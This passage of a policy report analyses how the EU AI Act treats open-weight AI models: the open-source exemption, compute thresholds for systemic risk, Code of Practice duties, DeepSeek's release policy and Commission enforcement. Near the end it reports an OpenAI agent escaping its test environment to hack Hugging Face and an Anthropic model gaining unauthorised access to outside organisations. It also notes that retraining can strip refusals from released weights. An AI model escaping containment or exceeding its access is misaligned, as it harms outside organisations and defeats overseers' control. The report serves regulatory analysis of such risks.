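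| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | No | No | No | Yes |

### The complaint about "open-washing"

Critics accuse companies of "open-washing", or calling a model open-source to gain the benefits of the label while sharing little. The term covers two practices. Some companies use the label for models whose licences fail the Commission's tests. This gives them no legal advantage, and the AI Office can check by reading the licence. Others meet every test but disclose very little about how they trained the model. The Act allows this, though they must still publish a summary of the training data.

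Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) objected to the exemption days after legislators agreed on it. It argued that open-source models could now be less well documented than closed ones, and that companies would adopt open licences to avoid even basic transparency, violating the spirit of those licences. It recommended keeping the exemption for AI systems and dropping it for models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) added that companies could exploit the Act's failure to define a free and open-source licence. The Commission's non-binding guidelines, published a month later, left them much less room to do so.

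The best-known evidence on how companies use the "open source" label is *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), which compared more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licensing. Many of the supposedly open-source models were "open weight" at best, and many providers withheld information about their training data. The survey is good evidence that companies use the label loosely, but it does not show how many did so to gain the exemption, because the duties did not apply until August 2025.

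*Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) reports that 97% of Chinese open-source models use permissive licences, only 12% disclose basic training data, and 88% are accessible in the EU. It names no study or sample for any of these figures, so they deserve little weight. It also treats the failure to disclose training data as a failure to meet the Act's definition of open source, which doesn't require disclosure. A provider that publishes no summary of its training data may well be breaking the Act, but the duty to publish one applies equally to closed models.

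*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes a search for the required summaries of training content using search engines, AI tools and an index of open-source models. By 20 January 2026 the researchers had found four, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, the Swiss Apertus models, the Polish model Bielik v3 11B and Bria 3.2. They may have missed some, and providers of older models still have time to comply, but four is still very few almost six months after the duty began to apply.

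The start of fines in August 2026 seems to have changed little on Hugging Face. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million description pages, along with discussions and records of changes, up to September. Only about 1,500 entries mentioned the AI Act, and the statements about compliance were mostly about who was responsible for it, not how anyone had achieved it.

### Does the exemption excuse developers from preventing misuse?

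*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) describes the Act as protecting open-source providers from the risks of downstream use by limiting their responsibilities to transparency.

Below the systemic-risk tier, Opal and Cobalt both have few responsibilities for how their models are later used. Article 53 doesn't require Cobalt to filter answers, check accounts, block customers or train its model to refuse criminal requests. Cobalt has to record the results of its evaluations, but the Article sets no score that a model must reach. If Cobalt removed all its safeguards and the criminal group used its model to attack the hospital, Cobalt would not have broken Article 53 by failing to stop them. Open-source status relieves Opal of paperwork and of the need for a representative, but not of a general safety duty, because the Act never placed one on providers of models in this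 tier.

An open-source licence does not exempt a system from the AI Omnibus's ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, because Article 2(12) leaves the banned practices in force. The ban applies to systems, not models, and covers those that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, unless they have reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus does recognise that what a provider can reasonably do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, and it mentions open-source releases specifically.

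If Cobalt offers its image model through a website, it is providing a system and needs these safeguards. Opal may fall outside the ban if it publishes only weights, because weights are a model. The two companies' safety duties could therefore differ because of the Act's distinction between models and systems. Opal would be in the same position even if its licence failed all of the Commission's tests.

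Liability for harm is a separate matter, and the new product liability rules have their own exclusion for open-source software.

### What the published weights replace

*Recital 102*, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, gives two reasons for the exemption. It states that open-source models can support research, innovation and economic growth, and it treats a model that meets the publication conditions as highly transparent. Open-source developers had lobbied for lighter rules. In EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AIAct*, a group of companies and nonprofits warned that the proposals at the time would create impractical barriers for contributors to open projects.

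Publishing the weights makes up for some of the missing documents. The triage start-up can test Opal's model on thousands of descriptions of chest pain without usage limits or Opal's permission, and a regulator can run its own tests in the same way.

Weights reveal little about how a developer made the model, and legislators partly accepted this. Recital 104 explains that an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or about compliance with copyright law, which is why developers must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy.

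The start-up loses fairly little if Opal meets the conditions for the exemption, because Opal must then publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and instructions for integrating it. The start-up mainly loses the details of where the training data came from and how Opal selected it, along with Opal's duty to keep the information up to date. If a model was trained on few medical records from women, the start-up might learn this from Cobalt's documents, but with Opal's model it would have to find out by testing. The start-up can also complain to the AI Office if Cobalt fails to provide its documents, but it has no such complaint against Opal.

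Open Future argues instead that the exemption mostly benefits careless developers, because a developer who already publishes most of this information could complete the documents with little extra work. This is a strong argument against exempting large companies, but a weaker one against exempting small teams of volunteers, who would have to maintain a formal file for regulators for as long as the model stayed in use.

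The AI Office loses more from the exemption than the start-up does. It can still request information from Opal and evaluate the model, but Opal never had to document its training process, its test results or the computing power it used for training, which is the main indicator of whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. If Opal is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there to keep a copy of the records or answer on its behalf.

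## When does a model count as a systemic risk, and does it matter whether it is open?

A general-purpose model enters the AI Act's stricter tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, whether or not its weights are published. Opal's and Cobalt's models took the same amount of computing to train, so the presumption applies to both or neither. Under Recital 104, an open-source licence does not exempt a model in this tier from the Act's obligations. However, openness can matter when the Commission assesses an individual model or revises the threshold.

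### How a model enters the tier

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets out two ways a model can be classified as a systemic risk. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The second is designation by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

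The 10^25 figure belongs to the first route. If a model exceeds it, the provider has to argue that the model should not be in the tier. A model below the figure can still qualify on its capabilities. The total includes the computation used for everything the developer does to improve the model before deployment. Recital 111 mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by an AI model).

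Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that developers reserve computing power well in advance, so under the Act they should know before training ends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, proposes that providers notify when they commit the resources for pre-training. Under Recital 112, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release.

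The provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission expects this argument to rest on the model's capabilities. Opal's argument would probably fail if it relied on the model's refusals, since users can remove them. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

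If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out. The provider can ask for a review from six months after designation, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission maintains its decision, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

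### Which open-weight models cross the line?

Outsiders can estimate a language model's training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual weights. For each token, the model performs two operations with each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations for each one.

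The word "active" matters because most of the largest open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many small sub-networks but run only a few of them for any one token. In *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports that its July 2026 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which only 104 billion are active.

The table applies the formula to pre-training alone. The figures for the newer models come from their developers' technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

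| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

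Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is well over the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model on many tests, used about a third of the threshold amount. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below the threshold before counting any later training. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and trained a single model to reproduce their skills. If that work counts towards the total, as Recital 111 suggests, V4-Pro probably exceeds the threshold. The formula is too rough to settle a 3% difference, so the AI Office would need DeepSeek's own records.

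Kimi K3 would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. Its predecessor K2 used almost that many and V4-Pro used twice as many, so K3 is very likely above the threshold. With V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, K3 would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes it as the largest open-source model in the world, but that ranking is based on total parameters, which don't by themselves show how much computing the training took.

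A recent model can also be large and stay far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The biggest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, has 379 billion parameters, of which about 23.6 billion are active. It would need roughly 71 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than twice as many as V4-Pro.

The Act sets no minimum number of parameters for the systemic-risk tier, although some press reports state that it starts at 70 billion. The number of parameters is one of several criteria for designation. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would cross the compute threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

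### Why the threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two years. The two-year figure is not far above the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

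The rate is uncertain and varies between developers. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. That is Moonshot's own figure and may leave out some sources of progress, such as better data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports that the new model's base version performs about as well as that of V4-Pro, released about five months earlier, while using far fewer active parameters. DeepSeek ran these tests itself and credits part of the gain to better selection of training data.

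Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the closed developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because developers need it to discover better methods. If his figures are typical, raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption from many of the world's best models.

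The largest training runs also keep growing. Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), citing a report by The Information, describes DeepSeek's plans for a model with 8 trillion parameters. Alibaba is aiming for 5 to 10 trillion. If DeepSeek activated the same share of parameters as in V4-Pro and trained on as many tokens, the run would take nearly 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither developer is certain to publish the weights.

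These two trends call for opposite corrections. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to write a working attack on a hospital network, has to lower the threshold every year, while one looking for the most advanced models has to raise it as more developers pass 10^25. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities points to the second aim, and the Commission's explanation in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models of the day. Erben and colleagues agree and recommend using compute to pick out the top 10 to 20 models. But an open-weight model can fall out of the top 20 and still be dangerous, and its developer can't withdraw it.

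Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold is still the original 10^25 in the Commission's edition of the Act, which is up to date to 27 July 2026 and incorporates the AI Omnibus.

### Models that learn from other models

A developer can save a great deal of computing by training its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. According to the market analysts Counterpoint Research, DeepSeek used its R1 model to write step-by-step reasoning, then trained six smaller open models on it, four based on Qwen and two on Llama. The smaller models acquired much of R1's reasoning ability. The American company Thinking Machines started the later training of its open model Inkling with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5.

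Recital 111 counts the computing used to generate such data, but this is tiny compared with the computing used to train the stronger model. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model the size of Kimi K3 could write 10 billion tokens for about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The recital doesn't mention the computing used to train the stronger model. If the AI Office leaves it out, a distilled model may be much more capable than other models with the same official total. If the AI Office includes it, a small developer's model could be far above the threshold because it was trained on a public dataset of AI answers.

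The problem is worse if the data comes from a closed model, because the developer that buys or copies the answers doesn't know how many parameters produced them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House*, an article for The Next Web, that a White House official alleged Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 on K3's test results, attributes some of Chinese models' progress to distillation but concludes that nobody outside the companies knows how much.

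Distillation supports testing what models can do more than it supports lowering the compute threshold, because even a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would miss a small model that learned a dangerous skill from a much larger one.

### Designation and the missing users

The Commission can deal with some of these cases by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. *Annex XIII* of the Act, reprinted by the compliance firm Prighter, lists the criteria the Commission must consider.

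| Criterion | How easy it is to check for a model people download |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Easy, because anyone can count them in the published file |
| Quality or size of the training data | Hard without the developer's records |
| Training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy | Possible to estimate from the active parameters, if the number of tokens is known |
| Types of input and output | Easy |
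| Benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Testable, but users can add tools and further training later |
| Reach in the EU market | Hard, because nobody registers everyone who runs a copy |
| Number of registered end-users | Hosting services can count their own, but private copies have none |

The annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Suppose the language model that Opal and Cobalt share has 60 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is then 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so neither company has to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. If Cobalt has 12,000 business customers in the EU, the presumption about reach applies to its version. Opal's version may be running in twice as many companies, but Opal has no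 customer list. A lawyer could argue that Opal has made the model available to every business registered on the hosting site, since the annex doesn't specify whose register counts. The Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria before designating either model.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another expert study for the Commission, suggests a way to count the users of open models. Each company that gives people access to a model, whoever developed it, would report its monthly users, and the regulator would add up the totals for each model. Small hosts would be exempt. The study rejects download counts and "likes" on hosting sites because they don't show how many people use a model in a given month or how many of them are in the EU. It leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports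 from hosts.

Their method does not count people who run a model only for themselves. That makes sense for the risks they have in mind, such as a political bias that gradually influences millions of users, but the method is much less useful for assessing deliberate misuse. In the hospital case, one criminal group did all the damage with one private copy, and counting users would not have revealed the danger beforehand.

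The criteria on autonomy and tools are more promising here. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated as posing systemic risk. The AI Office can test both on a downloaded copy without waiting for the developer to grant access.

The AI Office has begun to collect evidence. On 29 August 2026, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had sent formal requests for information to providers of advanced models. 张颖 (2026) reports in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that more than 30 providers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the first request focused on systemic risk. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients, so outsiders can't tell how many of them are open-weight developers.

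### Should open models face a different test?

The recitals give some support for taking openness into account. Recital 110 lists a developer's release strategy and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk. Recital 111 adds that thresholds could reflect how a provider will place a model on the market and how many people it may affect. The compute test in Article 51 includes none of these factors and is the same for every model.

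Lowering the threshold would be the simplest change. If it were 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, every model in the compute table would cross it, and regulators would learn about more models before their weights became public. But these would include DeepSeek-V3, which dates from 2024 and is no longer close to the most advanced models. Its provider could rebut the presumption fairly easily, and the AI Office would spend its time on such cases instead of the newest releases. A lower threshold would also reach smaller developers that have fewer people to handle the paperwork.

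Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the best-known case for keeping compute as the main filter. Compute correlates with capability, and regulators can measure it early and ask outsiders to verify it. No other measure they considered did as well. Regulators can still measure compute early and have it verified, but its link with capability has weakened. Erben and colleagues attribute this partly to synthetic data and to models that use more compute to reason when they answer a question. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) also objects that thresholds based on a single quantity depart from the Act's technologically neutral approach.

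A capability test would measure what regulators care about. One proposal in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines results from many existing benchmarks into a few underlying scores. A model that scored close to the leading models would enter the systemic-risk tier, however little compute was used to train it. Article 51 already allows this, since it lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators to the threshold.

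Whether a model appears to match the most advanced ones can depend on which benchmarks regulators choose, as Kimi K3 shows. In Moonshot's own selection of 35 tests, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. On a broader index that gives more weight to difficult tests, scaling01 put it 4.5 to 5.5 months behind the American frontier. Moonshot could cite the index to argue that K3 doesn't match the most advanced models, and the Commission could cite Moonshot's tests to argue that it does. None of the 35 tests covered hacking, biology or chemistry, where the worst misuse is most likely. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, and the scores stop being informative once most models do well. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, therefore recommends keeping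 compute as the criterion for now and offering a capability test as an alternative.

Capability results come later than compute figures because a model must be trained before it can be tested. This delay matters less for open releases, since the developer can withhold the weights until testing is finished. The tests could include adversarial fine-tuning, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

Supporters of a separate test for open release, such as Tse and colleagues, would go further and set a lower threshold for classifying open models as systemic risks. One objection is that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. Another is that developers might respond to a lower threshold by keeping their weights closed. These objections are weakest for the first downloadable model with a dangerous new skill.

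It is also unclear whether the Commission could set a separate compute threshold for open models on its own. Article 51 lets it amend the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model more capable. Recital 111 gives more support for a separate threshold, but a recital can't give the Commission powers that the article doesn't. Article 52 is more promising because it lets the Commission update the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission could add criteria on whether the provider will still be able to withdraw the model and how easily users can remove its safeguards. It would still have to assess models one at a time, and for an open release it would need to decide before the developer published the weights.

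## What must the developer of a systemic-risk model do once its weights are public, and can the EU enforce it?

The developer of a systemic-risk model has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights. Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Once the weights are public, the developer can't see most misuse or repair the copies, so it has to do most of the useful work before release. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer, fine it and require it to withdraw the model, but has no practical way to recall copies that people have downloaded.

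If the Commission designates the language model that Opal and Cobalt share as a systemic risk before either company releases it, both must meet all four duties.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider can show that it meets its duties by following the Code, but one that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only systemic-risk models.

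Under that chapter, a company writes a general framework for managing risk and then a separate report on each model. It must also decide which of its people are responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the process is adequate.

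The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list, although Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Article 55 still applies to companies that don't sign, but they haven't committed to the Code's more specific rules, such as its deadlines for reporting incidents.

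| Duty in Article 55 | What Cobalt can do after release | What Opal can do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Retest the version that all its customers use | Retest its own version and any modified copies it finds |
| Assess and reduce risks | Study its logs, add filters, block accounts and change the model | Watch public sources, publish warnings and offer a safer version |
| Report serious incidents | Search its logs for signs that its model was involved | Rely on police, researchers, journalists and users to tell it |
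| Keep the model secure | Protect the weights from theft | Protect its own service, but no longer the weights |

### Evaluation

Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The Code adds that testers should draw out as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could. This duty is heavier for Opal than for Cobalt, because Opal has to test a retrained model with added tools to match what such an attacker could do.

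OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss met this standard fairly well because it included hostile retraining. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was more limited because the testers didn't change the weights.

The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own. They are easy to find after an open model is released, since anyone can download it, but by then their results can't affect the decision to publish. Before release, outside evaluators need the developer's permission and usually its funding. DeepSeek agreed Concordia's fee in advance and did not make it depend on the findings, which removes one way to influence them. The AI Office is still working out who counts as qualified and independent, and selected Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on the question.

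### Assessing and reducing risks

The Code requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk for every systemic-risk model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the AI. They must define in advance how much risk they will accept, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

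Safeguards must suit the way the company releases the model and be robust against attacks, including further training. The Code's examples include filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving people access in stages, which can mean withholding the weights at first.

This is the most demanding part of the Code for Opal, which has to show that the model would be acceptably safe without refusals or filters, find a safeguard that lasts, or keep the weights private. The Code doesn't ban open release for any class of model, but a company that applied it strictly would sometimes have to decide against publishing the weights.

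Opal needs a larger safety margin than a closed developer would, to allow for dangers that nobody discovers until after release. Tse and colleagues suggest basing that margin on where people will use the model, who might use it in an attack, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. Opal has some influence over what the model can do, but almost none over the other three factors. If many hospitals run outdated software, Opal may have to delay release until they have improved their defences, even if its model hasn't changed.

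The duty continues after release, and the Code suggests several ways to monitor a model without logs. A company can collect feedback from users, pay people who report flaws, and watch software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Opal could search the hosting site for versions advertised as never refusing requests, test them, and ask the site to remove the worst. If Opal also runs a hosted service, the Code requires it to monitor the model there. This can reveal how some people misuse the model, but careful criminals would use the downloaded version instead.

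### Reporting serious incidents

Providers have to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

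In the hospital attack, a patient suffers a lasting injury, so the 15-day limit would apply even if no shorter limit did. If the police publish the program that locked the patient records, Cobalt can search its logs for requests that produced similar code. It may still miss them because the criminals disguised what they were doing. Opal has no logs to search, so unless someone else identifies its model, the deadline never starts to run.

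The Code expects signatories to look for incidents. It suggests that they review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for system builders, modifiers and users to report problems. The triage start-up would be a good source for Opal because it sees its patients' conversations and has no reason to hide. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, as 高 describes, but it is for complaints that a model provider has broken its duties, not for reports of every accident.

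A report also has to cover possible corrective measures, and Opal would have few to offer.

### Security that ends with publication

Article 55 requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. For a closed model, this mainly means preventing theft of the weights. The Code requires signatories to protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. Publication therefore ends this duty for Opal, since anyone can then download the weights.

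Security before release is still important, because anyone who stole the weights during testing could bypass Opal's decision about whether the model was safe enough to publish. After release, Opal still needs to protect its website and any hosted service from tampering. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the original file so the start-up can check that nobody has altered its copy.

The Code also exempts a closed model from its security rules if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A safety and security framework published by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains the same exception. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one already available. But each powerful open release then reduces the number of closed models companies have to protect. The exception also works poorly if a closed model is weaker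 in general but better at something dangerous, such as designing viruses. Comparing models within each risk area would avoid this problem.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek has adopted such a comparison for its own releases. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy has been described as China's first frontier policy tailored to open-weight distribution. DeepSeek remains committed to publishing weights, but a model it approves for its website and API no longer automatically qualifies for download.

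The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek rates each area separately, so a model with ordinary overall scores can still face the strictest rules if it is unusually good at hacking.

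| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to its "red lines", reduces the risks, considers a phased release and obtains its ethics committee's approval |
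| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the ethics committee approves |

DeepSeek's red lines are outcomes that it regards as unacceptable. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek will not release a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. It may pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

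Every model intended for download has to go through tests without the guardrails that run on DeepSeek's servers. This improves on testing only the hosted product, because Concordia had found large differences between the two. But none of the press accounts of the policy describes a requirement to also test the model after retraining it as an attacker would. A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests in DeepSeek's tests could therefore be retrained to comply with nearly all of them a week after release.

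### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek

钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a short report by a Chinese technology outlet, reports that DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework. The company relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits. It promises to state in each new model's description which risks it evaluated and why it published the model, but it does not promise to release the full analysis behind an L3 release. Outsiders would know that DeepSeek had judged the margin sufficient but could not check its size.

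DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases, which should give the evaluators some protection from commercial pressure. The committee is less independent, since some of its members come from the teams that build and sell the models. For similar reasons, 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep self-imposed commitments once safety conflicts with their business.

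The levels also move as other companies release new models. If Moonshot published the best hacking model available for download, DeepSeek could then publish one that was almost as good under the easier L1 rules. Like other tests of marginal risk, this approach does little to stop many small increases in risk from adding up.

L1 also depends on capability, which is only part of the risk. A new model with the same results as V4 Pro 0813 would probably fall into L1 and need no committee approval, despite its weak resistance to deliberate attacks. Concordia warned that a less capable model isn't necessarily safer to release. 刘 reports that DeepSeek recognises this in principle and considers how a model tends to behave and what resources it can use.

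DeepSeek's policy covers nearly the same four risk areas as the EU's Code, though it omits radiological and nuclear weapons, and both require a safety margin. These similarities don't show that DeepSeek wrote the policy to comply with EU law, because its red lines draw on a Chinese framework from Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers much the same dangers, and press accounts of the policy mention no commitment under the AI Act. ChinaTechNews itself comments that organisations subject to the Act may still need to test downloaded weights themselves.

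A signatory of the Code must send its safety analysis to the AI Office, whereas DeepSeek's policy is to keep the equivalent document internally. If V4-Pro is in the systemic-risk tier, as its training compute suggests, the Commission could still demand that document.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance under Article 91. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider may have to give access through an API or hand over source code.

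Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for ignoring one, refusing access or giving misleading answers. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing a request for information is an offence in its own right and that the powers apply wherever the company is based.

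The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A large closed developer could face a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. A developer that gives its models away may have little turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million however widely people use its models.

The Commission can also use some of these powers before release, when they would help most with an open model, but the AI Act has no general system of advance approval. Under the Code, a signatory has to give the AI Office its report by the time it places the model on the market, though in some cases it can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. This delay matters more for an open model than a closed one, because thousands of people could download the weights before the AI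 Office receives the full analysis.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the AI Office had been very cooperative until then and now expected companies to have their documents ready.

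Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) but did not name the more than 30 recipients, so there is no public confirmation that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba had to answer. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September, which seems to be the day the Commission confirmed them at a press briefing.

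The requests covered copyright as well as safety. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data. These companies could well include some open-weight developers, since few had published a summary by January 2026.

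In October the AI Office turned its attention to two incidents at closed developers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the resulting requests to both companies for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

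Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One possible argument against the Commission is that a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and a model under test may not have reached the market yet. In the Commission's favour, Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its use. The answer also matters for open-weight models, because if the Commission could act only after a model reached the market, it could not intervene before the weights were released, the only time it could still prevent copying.

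### Is the enforcement too weak?

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". He reportedly called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The episode suggests that incident reporting was not working well, even for a company that had signed the Code and could watch its own systems. It doesn't show that the AI Office failed to use its powers, because the attack took place in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules.

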